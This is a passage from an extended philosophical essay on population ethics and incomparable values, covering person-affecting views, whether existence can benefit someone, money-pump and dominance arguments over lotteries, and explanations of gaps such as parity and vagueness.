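The original and swapped outcomes contain the same two kinds of life, and neither twin is better off than the other in either outcome. An impartial judge should therefore count the two outcomes as equally good. The third outcome is better than the swapped one, because each twin has the same career in both and neither has asthma in the third. By transitivity, the third outcome is better than the original.

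But the third outcome isn't better for anyone. Cat would go from being a philosopher with asthma to being a healthy artist, and those lives are incomparable. Dana would make the opposite change, and those lives are incomparable too. So the restriction implies that the third outcome is not better than the original, and we must reject one of the steps.

Denying that an outcome is better when it is better for everybody would be strange, particularly for someone who thinks that outcomes can be better only by being better for people. Nebel regards transitivity as beyond question, and thinks that rejecting impartiality is the least implausible way to keep the restriction, though still worse than giving the restriction up. A defender of the restriction could also deny that lives can be incomparable, but it would be surprising if a view about whom things are good for committed us to that.

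Bader's approach handles the case if each life has two scores, as in the earlier example of fame and love. Suppose the philosopher's life scores 6 and 3 with asthma and 7 and 4 without it, while the artist's life scores 3 and 6 with asthma and 4 and 7 without it. Then neither kind of life is better than the other, with or without asthma. The original outcome totals 9 on each score and the healthy one totals 11 on each, so the healthy one is better. This is the right answer, but it has the same drawback as the answer about Ann and Beth, because the ranking depends on which lives people live and not on whether anyone's life gets better.

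### Whether existence can be better for someone

Comparativism is the view that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. If it is true, the non-identity problem has a simple solution, because Beth's existence is better for her. John Broome gave the best-known argument against comparativism. He argued that if it is better for Beth that she exists, then it would have been worse for her never to have existed. But if she had never existed, there would have been no Beth for anything to be worse for.

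Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, deny that the second step follows from the first. They treat "better for" as a three-way relation between a person and two possible states. Possible states are abstract, so we can compare them even if only one of them comes about. If Beth exists, all three are available, and her life can be better for her than non-existence. If she had never existed, the relation would not have held, because the person would have been missing. So non-existence is worse for Beth, given that she exists, but it would not have been worse for her if she had never existed. We usually move from "is worse" to "would have been worse" without noticing, because the person usually exists in both of the outcomes we compare.

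Melinda Roberts assigns people who don't exist a well-being level of zero. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject this, since nobody can have a level of well-being without existing. They instead use a test in which each person has a guardian angel who cares only about that person. One outcome is better for the person than another if the angel would prefer it for the person's sake. The angel would prefer non-existence to a miserable life, and a good life to non-existence, without having to assign a level of well-being to a non-existent person.

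The first of those preferences is easier to accept than the second. If a life would be nothing but agony, it makes sense to hope for that person's sake that it never begins. It is less clear that anyone can wish for a happy life to begin for the sake of a person who will otherwise never exist. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also admit that the test may be circular. If preferring something for Beth's sake just means preferring what is better for her, the angel's preferences cannot explain what "better for" means, though the test might still show how the two ideas are related.

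The claim that a comparison needs two existing sides may also rule out too many comparisons. Two incompatible outcomes never both come about, so if both had to, no outcome could be better than any other, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz observe. In *Comparing existence and non-existence*, Greaves and Cusbert (2021) similarly object that the metaphysical argument for rejecting comparativism implies that no world is better than any other for any person. This weakens the general argument, but Bader can still ask what could make non-existence worse for someone when there are no facts about how that person's life goes.

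Bader's further objection applies even if Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right. If R comes about, it is better for the third person than P, but if P comes about, that person doesn't exist, so there is nobody for whom R would have been better. Whether R benefits anyone therefore depends on whether it comes about. Bader argues that a ranking of all outcomes by total personal good needs a stronger comparativism, on which the comparison holds whichever outcome comes about. Roberts's view would supply that, but only by assigning well-being to people who don't exist.

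Adler (2024), in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, finds the explanation given by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz persuasive and works out its consequences. In Adler's model, a person who is better off in one outcome than in another has a claim to the first. Claims vary in strength, and the ranking of two outcomes depends on the balance of all the claims between them. If existence can benefit people, Beth has a stronger claim to the outcome in which she exists than Ann has to the other. More generally, when two outcomes contain equally many people, their ranking does not depend on whether the same people exist in both. Adler thus reaches Bader's verdict about Ann and Beth while keeping the idea that the better outcome is better for someone.

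The model doesn't have to be utilitarian. Adler thinks that the claims of worse-off people plausibly weigh more, which favours transfers from the better off to the worse off. But the model must ignore desert, because letting claims vary with what people deserve leads to inconsistencies. Adler also notes that the model implies the person-affecting restriction only if all levels of well-being are comparable. Nebel's twins don't meet this condition.

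The third person in R has a claim to R, and nobody has a claim to P, so R is better. However, the eleven trillion people in Z each have a weak claim to exist, and together their claims can outweigh the strong claims of the ten billion people in A. If well-being is complete and measurable, Adler's model therefore implies the repugnant conclusion. Adler considers this a real drawback, though a growing number of population ethicists think a theory can be acceptable even if it implies this conclusion. Bader's ranking avoids the conclusion because A and Z have different numbers of people, but for the same reason it doesn't imply that A is better than Z.

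## The case for a complete ranking

Bader's theory leaves A and Z unranked, and critical-range utilitarianism leaves P and R unranked. Some philosophers think that no correct theory has gaps like these. They argue that an agent whose ranking has gaps can make a series of trades that guarantees a loss, that the meaning of "better" rules out gaps, and, most recently, that two very plausible principles about lotteries contradict each other if there are gaps.

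### Trading down through a gap

Let P⁺ contain the same two people as P, but at 6 and 5. A planner who follows same-number utilitarianism thinks P⁺ is better than P, and thinks R, which has three people, is incomparable with both. Such a planner can lose in two steps:

1. The plan is to bring about P⁺. Someone offers a switch to R, and the planner may accept because P⁺ is not better than R.
2. The plan is now R. Someone offers a switch to P, and the planner may accept because R is not better than P.

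The planner started with P⁺ and ends with P, which is worse for one person and better for nobody. This is a money pump, like the stamp collector's. But the collector wants to make each swap, whereas the planner does not prefer to make either switch and could have refused both. The argument therefore needs the premise that rational preferences should not even permit a sure loss.

The loss can be repeated for ever. Suppose that lives have separate scores for fame and for love, as in the earlier example. Someone can move from (7, 4) to (3, 6), then to (6, 3), (2, 5) and (5, 2). Each of these lives is incomparable with the one before it, yet the four moves together lower both scores by two points.

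One protection is to refuse every switch that isn't an improvement. *Why Not Subagents?* describes an agent with two parts that have different tastes in pizza. The agent gets random offers to trade its pizza for another, and accepts only if both parts prefer the new topping. An agent like this never trades P⁺ for R, so nobody can move it from P⁺ through R to P. It would also keep R if it started with R, so what it ends up with depends on what it started with.

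Sami Petersen and Thornley have defended a less restrictive rule, which is never to take an option worse than one you have already turned down. The planner may still switch from P⁺ to R, but doing so turns down P⁺. Since P is worse than P⁺, the rule then forbids switching to P. The planner ends up with either P⁺ or R, and neither is worse than anything on offer.

Johan Gustafsson, who defends the money pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what one can still reach. This principle, decision-tree separability, conflicts with the rule. Suppose two planners have R and are offered P. One gave up P⁺ to get R, and the other had R from the start. Under the rule, the second may switch to P and the first may not, although they have the same preferences and the same remaining options.

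The principle is natural for someone with complete preferences, because how they reached the remaining options doesn't change which one is best, but it is less obvious for someone whose preferences have gaps. Neither R nor P is better, so the planner has to choose on some other basis, and avoiding a series of choices that adds up to a loss seems as good a basis as any. A planner who forgets P⁺ can still lose, but that seems to be a reason to keep records rather than to rank P and R.

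Even a successful money pump argument would only show how an agent ought to arrange its preferences. Different planners could protect themselves by ranking P and R in opposite orders, so it wouldn't follow that either outcome is better.

### What "better" means in ordinary speech

In *The Case for Comparability* (2023), Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl argue for completeness from the way comparative words work. On their principle, for any adjective F that comes in degrees, if two things are both F to some degree, then one of them is at least as F as the other. So if two outcomes are both good to some degree, one is at least as good as the other. The principle doesn't require an answer to whether Beethoven's fifth symphony is redder than a car, because the symphony isn't red to any degree. The paper denies that some lives are incomparable, which Nebel's case of the twins assumed.

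Much of the evidence for a complete ranking consists of inferences that sound valid, such as "Max's room isn't as tidy as Josh's, so Josh's room is tidier." If the same pattern holds for "good", then whenever one outcome is not as good as another, the other is better, so there can be no gaps in the ranking.

If a Honda is fast and a Ford isn't, the Honda is faster. Likewise, if one career is good and another isn't, the first is better. This is very hard to deny. Now suppose that two careers as a clarinettist differ only by $10 a year, and that both are incomparable with some career in law. Suppose also that the two salaries fall together until only the better-paid clarinet career is good. Any law career is then either good, and so better than the lower-paid clarinet career, or not good, and so worse than the better-paid one, which means that no law career is incomparable with both. Yet the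 trade-off between law and music is much the same here as it was at higher salaries, so it would be odd for the incomparability to disappear at this point.

*The Case for Incomparability*, a draft reply to Dorr and his co-authors, appeals to the vagueness of "good". On one common theory of vagueness, it can be definitely true that in some pair of careers $10 apart, one is good and the other is not, without this being definitely true of any particular pair. This makes the boundary less sharp, but wherever we draw it, the ranking still has no gaps between careers on opposite sides.

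The draft's argument about tidy rooms is stronger. "As tidy as" and "at least as tidy as" are supposed to be true in the same circumstances. But the inference "Max's room is not at least as tidy as Josh's, so Josh's is tidier" is much less compelling than the same inference with "not as tidy as". The draft's explanation is what linguists call negative strengthening. Someone who calls a wine "not good" usually conveys that it is bad, although a wine that is merely all right is also not good. In the same way, "not as tidy" may convey "less tidy" without strictly meaning it.

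Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl had anticipated this. A speaker can normally take back something the words only suggest. It is fine to say that Riley isn't happy but isn't unhappy either, but it sounds wrong to say that Riley isn't as happy as Cassidy but Cassidy isn't happier either. The draft responds that a person could reasonably claim to be neither more confident of one thing than of another nor at least as confident of the second as of the first. But this example uses "at least as", and the puzzle was about "as" on its own, so the objection seems to stand.

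People also say that neither of two comedians is funnier and that they aren't equally funny. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl compare this to saying that someone is neither bald nor not bald, which nobody means literally and which is a way of pointing out a borderline case. An objection in the draft is that someone who is borderline bald has a definite number of hairs, close to one fuzzy line, while the comedians would have to be close to two lines at once, one between "less funny" and "equally funny" and the other between "equally funny" and "funnier". No shade is on both the border between black and grey and the border between grey and white. The vagueness might instead lie in how wit, irony and stage presence combine into an overall amount of funniness, but that view is hard to distinguish from the view that no single way of combining them is correct.

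The draft's best counterexample comes from physics. According to special relativity, some pairs of events happen in one order for one observer and in the opposite order for another observer moving differently. Physicists conclude that neither event is really earlier and that the two aren't really simultaneous either. "Early" is an ordinary adjective, and the case involves no vagueness. A defender of the principle can answer that physicists use the word in a technical sense, but the physicists thought they were discovering something about time.

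If "earlier" can turn out to have gaps, "better" probably can too. Even if the argument from language works, the complete ranking it gives us may be of little use. If every apparent gap is a case of vagueness, then either one of P and R is better or they are equally good, but there may be no definite answer about which of these is true. A planner choosing between them would then have no more guidance than before.

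### Two lotteries over incomparable lives

The most recent argument is about what happens when people face risks. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, rely on two principles:

- Negative Dominance: one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.
- Personal Good: if one lottery gives some people an unambiguously better prospect than another, and gives everyone else an equally good prospect, then it is better overall.

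One prospect is unambiguously better for someone than another if, for every benchmark life, it gives that person at least as high a chance of a life at least that good, and for some benchmark a higher chance. *Share the Sugar*, an earlier version of the paper, applies Personal Good only when each possible person has the same chance of existing in both lotteries, so the principle is neutral on whether existing is good for anyone. Personal Good also assumes less than Harsanyi's Pareto axiom, because it doesn't require that people's prospects be worth their expected utility.

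The case for Negative Dominance is that we choose a lottery for the sake of its possible outcomes. Suppose you know all the chances and how every pair of outcomes compares. If no outcome of one lottery is better than any outcome of the other, it is hard to see what could require you to choose the first.

Nebel's example of the twins Cat and Dana can show how the principles conflict. Let a be the life of a philosopher with asthma, a⁺ the life of a healthy philosopher, and b the life of an artist with asthma. a⁺ is better than a, and b is incomparable with both. A fair coin flip determines which lives the twins will have. Each pair lists Cat's life first.

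| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | (a, b) | (b, a) |
| Lottery 2 | (a⁺, a⁺) | (b, b) |

Lottery 1 gives each twin an even chance of a or b. Lottery 2 gives each twin an even chance of a⁺ or b. Since a⁺ is better than a, Lottery 2 gives both twins a better prospect, and by Personal Good it is better overall.

The outcomes (b, b) and (a, b) differ only in Cat's life, and the two lives that Cat might have are incomparable. There seems to be no basis for calling either outcome better, so the outcomes are incomparable too. The same reasoning shows that (b, b) is incomparable with (b, a), and that (a, a) is incomparable with both outcomes of Lottery 1. A small enough improvement doesn't make incomparable outcomes comparable, an idea that the small-improvement argument also uses, so (a⁺, a⁺) is incomparable with both outcomes of Lottery 1 as well. No outcome of Lottery 2 is therefore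 better than any outcome of Lottery 1. Negative Dominance then implies that Lottery 2 is not better, which contradicts what Personal Good implies.

The scores in the previous section's version of the twins case model this. If a is (6, 3), a⁺ is (7, 4) and b is (3, 6), both outcomes of Lottery 1 total (9, 9). The outcomes of Lottery 2 total (14, 8) and (6, 12), and neither reaches 9 on both scores.

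Someone might object that (a⁺, a⁺) is better than (a, b), since it is better for Cat and worse for nobody. But Tarsney and colleagues point out that this way of ranking outcomes produces a cycle. Let b⁺ be the life of a healthy artist. In the sequence (a⁺, a), (a, b⁺), (b⁺, b), (b, a⁺), each outcome would be better than the next, and the last would be better than the first, because at each step one twin's life gets worse and the other's changes to an incomparable one. Others may think that (a, a) is better than (a, b) because it is more equal, but we can then put the improvement in Lottery 1 instead. Personal Good then favours the lottery with the less equal outcomes, which makes it even harder to find an outcome that is better.

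Nebel's own argument about the twins works only against those who accept the person-affecting restriction, so a defender of gaps can avoid it by rejecting the restriction. Rejecting it doesn't avoid the dominance argument, which relies only on the much weaker claim that if two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and the two lives are incomparable, then so are the outcomes.

Weakening the independence axiom doesn't help either, because the argument about the twins never uses that axiom. Weakening it does help with a related puzzle. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Lederman considers preferences with more than one dimension. A coin toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) averages (1, 1), which is better than (0, 0) on both dimensions. But if neither prize is preferable to (0, 0), Negative Dominance rules out preferring the toss. The agent with two vetoes would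 be in this position if each part cared about a different dimension. Each part would veto the prize that was worse for it, although both would do better on average by agreeing in advance to accept either prize. Lederman describes a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence, but it assumes that things are fully comparable within each dimension. If each person's good is one of the dimensions, incomparable lives violate that assumption.

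### Gaps between populations

If we replace b with never existing, we get a version of the argument that applies to population size. Suppose that two people will be at level 5 whatever we do, as in P. In Lottery 1, Ann also exists on heads and Beth on tails, each at level 3. In Lottery 2, both exist on heads, at level 3.1, and neither exists on tails. Ann and Beth each have an even chance of existing in each lottery, and each would have a better life in Lottery 2, so Lottery 2 is better by Personal Good.

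But Lottery 1 always produces three people, while Lottery 2 produces either four or two. Same-number utilitarianism therefore leaves every outcome of Lottery 1 incomparable with every outcome of Lottery 2. So does critical-range utilitarianism with a range from 0 to 4. Negative Dominance then implies that Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1, so neither theory can satisfy both principles.

Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, reach a similar conclusion about theories that use a set of utility functions for the overall ranking, as Kurata and Nakamura's model does for each person's ranking. Using such a set, together with basic axioms and a principle much like Personal Good, leads to a form of utilitarianism with a set of critical levels. Adding Negative Dominance rules out the remaining gaps in the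 ranking of populations of different sizes.

Gaps can also come from weighing total well-being against equality, as under the first section's rule that a better outcome can have neither a lower total nor a larger difference between the best off and the worst off. Take two pairs of people:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 8, 2 and 4, 4 | 4, 4 and 8, 2 |
| Lottery 2 | 8.1, 2 and 8, 2 | 4, 4 and 4, 4 |

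The first person has an even chance of 8 or 4 in Lottery 1 and of 8.1 or 4 in Lottery 2. Everyone else has the same chances in both, so Lottery 2 is better by Personal Good. Both outcomes of Lottery 1 have a total of 18 and a difference of 6. Lottery 2 results in either a total of 20.1 with a difference of 6.1 or a total of 16 with no difference. Neither is better than a total of 18 with a difference of 6, so by Negative Dominance Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1.

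Egalitarians can reject Personal Good for the same reason they already had for rejecting Harsanyi's Pareto axiom: a coin toss can improve everyone's prospects and still be certain to end in inequality. But this reason depends on caring about equality, so it doesn't help someone whose ranking is incomplete because some lives are incomparable.

People who keep both principles, and so accept a complete ranking of outcomes, have some reason to rank lotteries completely too. Suppose a coin toss yields one population on heads and another on tails. Replace the tails population with an equally good one made up of different people. Then move those people to heads, so that heads yields everyone and tails yields nobody. Nobody's prospects have changed, so by Personal Good the new toss is as good as the old one. Tarsney and colleagues show how to reduce any two lotteries with finitely many outcomes and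 rational probabilities so that each offers a single population, with the same probability in both lotteries. The better lottery is then the one that offers the better population. The proof also assumes transitivity, and that for any population, different people could make up an equally good one.

### Which principle to give up

The best option for someone who believes in incomparable lives is probably to give up Negative Dominance. One justification is that the overall goodness of an outcome only summarises how good it is for each person. We can say that (2, 0) is better than (0, 1), but the more basic facts are that it is better for the first person by 2 and worse for the second by 1. If we compare lotteries only by these summaries, we may overlook what each person stands to gain.

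Theories that add up lists of scores already satisfy Personal Good and violate Negative Dominance. On average, Lottery 2 gives the twins a total of (10, 10), compared with (9, 9) for Lottery 1, so these theories rank Lottery 2 higher even though neither of its outcomes is better. Gustafsson has proposed a form of critical-range utilitarianism that does the same.

This is a considerable drawback, because someone could know that no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1 and still have to regard Lottery 2 as the better choice. Learning how the coin would land would remove the reason for choosing Lottery 2, whether the result was heads or tails.

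Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker principle that may explain why Negative Dominance seems right. Suppose we fill in all the gaps in the ranking in some acceptable way. If we rank a at least as high as b, then (a⁺, a⁺) is better than (a, b). If we rank b higher, then (b, b) is better than (a, b). Either way, some outcome of Lottery 2 is better than some outcome of Lottery 1, though which one depends on how we fill in the gaps. The weaker principle requires only this, and Tarsney and colleagues conjecture that it is consistent with Personal Good when lotteries and populations are finite.

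The weaker principle appeals to people who think a gap just means there is no definite answer about which complete ranking is correct. But that is very close to Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl's view that apparent gaps are cases of vagueness. The principle is less helpful to people who think gaps are more than this kind of indefiniteness.

Giving up Negative Dominance also means giving up a stronger principle that some defenders of gaps, including Miriam Schoenfield and Ryan Doody, rely on. According to this principle, one gamble isn't better than another if, however chance turns out, its prize is not at least as good as the other's. The principle already conflicts with Stochastic Dominance, which favours a gamble that offers a better distribution of chances, in cases of opaque sweetening. In these cases, a coin toss decides which of two incomparable prizes goes in which of two boxes, and one box also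 contains a small bonus. Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends Stochastic Dominance in these cases. Negative Dominance doesn't conflict with Stochastic Dominance there, so giving it up is a further loss.

The alternative is to give up Personal Good. Bader, who noticed the puzzle independently, has told Tarsney and his co-authors that he would do this. The option has some appeal, because we get no benefit from how our lives might have gone, so perhaps a lottery isn't good for anyone until we know its result. But then, in the test proposed by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, the twins' guardian angels could both choose Lottery 2 even though it isn't the better lottery.

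That is an awkward position for someone who thinks that goodness is always goodness for someone. Moore could give up Personal Good easily, because he thought an outcome could have value beyond what it contributes to anyone's life. The relationship view already ranks F above C even though both people are better off in C. But for those who start from what is good for each person, Personal Good seems little more than that starting point applied to risk. The same starting point supports the claim that if two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and the two lives are incomparable, then the outcomes are incomparable too. It also leads to many of the gaps in their rankings, because they doubt that existing can be compared with never existing. So they are committed to almost everything the argument needs, and Negative Dominance is the only premise they can reject without abandoning their own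 reasons.

They can at least point out that one of the two principles needs an exception anyway. Suppose possible people are divided into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A random process stops at the first stage with probability 1/3, at the second with probability 2/9, at the third with probability 4/27, and so on. Only the groups up to the stage where it stops will exist. In one lottery, the last of these groups is at −1 and everyone in the earlier groups is at 1. The total is always −1. If the process stops at the third stage, for example, the total is 1 + 2 − 4. The other lottery reverses all the signs, so its total is always 1. Yet anyone who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life in the first lottery and a one-third chance in the second, so Personal Good favours the first. On the total view, Negative Dominance rules that out, even though that view leaves no gaps between these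 outcomes.

The example doesn't show that either principle fails for two people and a single coin, since many principles that fail in infinite cases hold in finite ones. But it gives individualists their own reason to distrust Negative Dominance, which here blocks the lottery that is better for everybody. They may also find it odd that principles about gambling should settle whether a philosopher's life can be incomparable with an artist's, when that seems to be a question about the two lives.

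## The case for leaving gaps in the ranking

The argument from lotteries assumes that some lives are incomparable and shows the drawbacks of believing this. The main reason to believe it is the older, simpler observation that, for some pairs of lives, making one slightly better doesn't seem to settle which is better.

### An artist, a banker and a small raise

Suppose someone could become an artist or a banker and would do well at either. The artist's life would be more fulfilling and the banker's more comfortable, and after much thought neither seems better. A raise of $1,000 a year would improve the banker's life. If the two lives were equally good, the raise would therefore make the banker's life better than the artist's, but it doesn't seem to. So the two lives are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are incomparable.

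This is the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 1958 R. Duncan Luce credited a version about preferences to Howard Raiffa. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known version about value in 1986, using the example of a lawyer and a clarinettist.

The argument requires the judgement that neither life is better, not just the lack of a judgement that one is. Suppose two sealed envelopes contain cash, and nobody can tell which holds more, even after someone adds a dollar to one. It is still true that one holds more or they hold the same amount. Careers may be similar. It is hard to know how either life would feel after thirty years, and a person who is merely unsure which is better will react to a small raise just as the argument predicts.

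We can remove this kind of ignorance by imagining that we have a full biography of each life. Parfit thought that the comparison would still be imprecise, and that we would learn this if we knew all the facts. But someone could know everything that happens in both lives and still not know how much comfort is worth. The argument can't refute an opponent who says that there is an exact fact about this which nobody can discover, though it does show how much that opponent has to believe.

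The difference between a gap and ignorance affects what a person should do. Someone who doesn't know which life is better has a reason to find out, and can meanwhile act on the probabilities. If there is a gap, no investigation will reveal which life is better, and it makes no sense to ask how likely each is to be better.

### Four explanations

Raz accepted the argument's conclusion and also thought that some relationships depend on such gaps in the ranking. People are usually indignant if someone offers them money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz traced this to the judgement that companionship and money are incommensurable. He didn't mean that companionship is worth more than any sum, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. But the example shows at most that a good spouse has to *believe* there is a gap, and that belief could be false.

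Ruth Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argued that things with value are never incomparable, and that there are more ways of comparing them than most people suppose. Chang holds that the artist's life and the banker's may be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Such lives are comparable on this view, since a positive relation holds between them, but they still leave a gap in the ranking.

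Chang's main argument for parity compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they don't seem exactly equal. Chang imagines a row of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. So Mozart remains comparable with each sculptor as we move back up the row to Michelangelo.

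The argument that small changes never make comparable outcomes incomparable resembles the old paradox that nobody is ever bald, because losing one hair never makes a man bald. If small changes can make a man bald, they can probably also make comparable outcomes incomparable. Parity also may not be a new relation, since Erik Carlson has defined it using only the three standard ones.

On the vagueness view, the ranking has no gaps. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Some are definitely redder than the orange, some definitely aren't, and some are borderline. Broome assumes that a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, or "sharpenings", and that a claim is definitely true when it is true on all of them. The artist's life is better on some sharpenings of "better", and the banker's is better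 on others. On every sharpening, one life is better or the two are equally good, so the ranking is complete, although there is often no definite answer about which of two lives is better.

Broome used to support this with the collapsing principle. If X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y isn't better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for holidays and doesn't care about size otherwise. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is indefinite whether France is better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, which is possible only if France is definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large.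 Elson still thinks that gaps are cases of vagueness. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, he argues without the principle that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about these cases.

Another explanation starts from the different ways in which a life can be good. Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, define a dimension of value as a distinct respect in which things can be good or bad and which affects their overall value. If one thing is better than another on one dimension and no worse on the others, it is better overall. Chang denies this, because adding pleasure to a life can unbalance it and make it worse. Hedden and Muñoz answer that balance must then be a dimension too. A life with 50 units each of pleasure and meaning might score 0 for balance, while one with 100 units of pleasure and 50 of meaning might score −100, so the second life is worse on the balance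 dimension.

They don't claim that gaps arise because the dimensions lack an exchange rate, but their account fits well with that idea. Suppose the artist has 8 units of fulfilment and 3 of comfort, and the banker has 3 and 8. Suppose also that any rate from counting fulfilment double to counting comfort double is acceptable, and that one life is better only if it scores higher at every acceptable rate.

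| Life | Fulfilment, comfort | Fulfilment counts double | Comfort counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | 8, 3 | 19 | 14 |
| Banker | 3, 8 | 14 | 19 |
| Banker with a small raise | 3, 8.5 | 14.5 | 20 |
| Banker with a huge raise | 3, 14 | 20 | 31 |

The small raise makes the banker better off but leaves the gap with the artist. The huge raise closes it.

### What would tell them apart

Everyone in this dispute can accept the table. Raz can say the first two lives are incomparable. Chang can say they must be on a par, since a large enough raise makes the banker's life better. Broome can treat each exchange rate as one way of making "better" precise. So asking people about ever larger raises won't decide between the explanations.

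Broome suggests that inside the gap, before banking is definitely better, the case for it seems to get stronger as the banker's pay rises. Vagueness explains this, because the banker's life is better on more and more sharpenings. If the two lives are simply incomparable, the smaller raises seem to make no difference. This is a good objection to bare incomparability, but not to the explanation from dimensions. At the original salary, the banker is ahead when a unit of fulfilment is worth less than one unit of comfort. After the small raise, the banker is ahead when that unit is worth less than 1.1 units of comfort, so more of the acceptable rates favour banking.

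Those two explanations now differ only on whether a single exchange rate is correct. On the vagueness view, it is definitely true that one of the lives is at least as good as the other, though there may be no answer as to which. On the view that the gap is real, neither life is at least as good as the other. Few people have intuitions about which of these is true, so the best evidence may come from what each view implies about choices.

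### Choosing when nothing is best

When no option is at least as good as all the others, Amartya Sen's rule is to choose any option that no other option is better than. Someone choosing among the artist's life, the banker's life and the same banker's life on lower pay may choose either of the first two, but not the third. A stricter rule that permits only options at least as good as every alternative would permit none of them.

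Chang takes a middle position, on which a choice is justified if the option is on a par with the alternatives, but not if they are incomparable. That seems too strict, since someone offered two incomparable careers still has to do something. Broome points out that people can rationally choose an option without thinking it better. Buridan's ass, which starved between its options, was irrational because it couldn't choose one without thinking it better.

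A weakness of Sen's rule is that it permits the moves in a money pump when choices come one after another. Broome's example is a student described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who must either stay in occupied France with his mother or leave to join the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe passage on the first day because he wants to stay. The next day the safe route has closed, and he accepts a dangerous one. On each day, no available option was better than the one he chose, but he ends up with a dangerous passage when he could have had a safe one.

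Broome argues that vagueness gives the best account of the student's mistake. The safe passage is definitely better than the dangerous one, so on every sharpening, either the safe passage is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous passage. This means that one of his two choices was wrong on every sharpening. He therefore definitely made a wrong choice, though there is normally no answer as to which one it was. If the options are instead truly incomparable, Broome thinks the student may have done nothing wrong.

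This is an advantage, but it doesn't help the student much on the second day. Broome denies that having turned down the safe passage means the student now ought to stay. Petersen and Thornley defend a rule against taking any option worse than one already turned down. That rule does require him to stay, and people who believe in gaps can adopt it too.

### Sugar in a sealed box

Gaps also make it hard to choose under risk. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes preferences that are "insensitive to mild sweetening". Someone with such preferences has no preference between A and B. They prefer A⁺ to A and B⁺ to B, but have no preference between A⁺ and B or between A and B⁺. Suppose A is a skiing holiday, B is a beach holiday, and the plus sign stands for an extra dollar. A fair coin toss has determined what is in two sealed boxes.

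| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | A | B |
| Sweetened box | B⁺ | A⁺ |

Each box offers an even chance of either holiday, and the sweetened box always adds a dollar, so it seems obviously better, as Stochastic Dominance implies. But if the coin landed heads, the choice is between A and B⁺, and if it landed tails, the choice is between B and A⁺. This person has no preference in either case, so they know that they wouldn't prefer the sweetened box after looking inside both.

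If the person just did not know which holiday is better, there would be no puzzle, because each box has the same chance of containing the better one and the sweetened box also contains a dollar.

Hare concludes that we should take the sugar. Bader, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), agrees that we should use Stochastic Dominance here, but there is no consensus. The main opposing argument is that we may always defer to what we would prefer if we knew everything. Francis and Gustafsson reply with a choice between two options that depend on a coin toss. One gives A⁺ on heads and A on tails, and the other gives the reverse. Anyone who knew how the coin had landed would prefer one option, but before finding out, we should be indifferent. So we can't adopt every attitude that we know we would have with full information, and defenders of the argument need to explain why a lack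 of preference should be an exception.

They also look at the considerations behind each preference. Suppose the prizes are careers as a lawyer and a poet, with the dollar added to the salary. Poetry is more fulfilling, but both gambles offer the same chance of becoming a poet, so fulfilment favours neither. The sweetened gamble pays a dollar more on average, so money favours it. Nothing else matters to the person choosing, so nothing favours the plain gamble overall. This reply is strong if gaps come from several dimensions of value, but weaker if two lives can be incomparable without separate respects to add up.

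Refusing the extra dollar also has a serious drawback. The refusal rests on the rule that we shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences that obeys this rule will violate transitivity.

### Independence or Negative Dominance

Taking the sugar doesn't violate Negative Dominance, since A⁺ is better than A. A different conflict arises when none of a lottery's prizes is better than any of the alternative's. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) imagines a collector who values each additional marble as much as the last, values matchsticks in the same way, and neither likes nor dislikes gambling. The collector has no preference between keeping what they have and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles. In Lederman's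 Hard Game, a coin toss decides which trade takes place.

If we write matchsticks first and marbles second, this is the earlier toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4). On average it yields a gain of one matchstick and one marble, but Negative Dominance rules out preferring it to (0, 0).

It is tempting to blame the averaging. A toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) has the same average, although its prizes are quite different. Lederman therefore averages only when the prizes differ in a single dimension, and uses the Independence axiom for the rest:

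1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is as good as not playing. So is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By Independence, rolling a four-sided die for those four prizes is also as good as not playing.
3. Improve two of the prizes, changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). The improved die roll is better than not playing.
4. Two of the prizes are now (0, 4) and (−4, 4), which differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of them is as good as (−2, 4). The other two are (4, 0) and (4, −4), which differ only in marbles, so an even chance of them is as good as (4, −2).
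5. By Independence, the improved die roll is as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2). That is the Hard Game, so the Hard Game is better than not playing.

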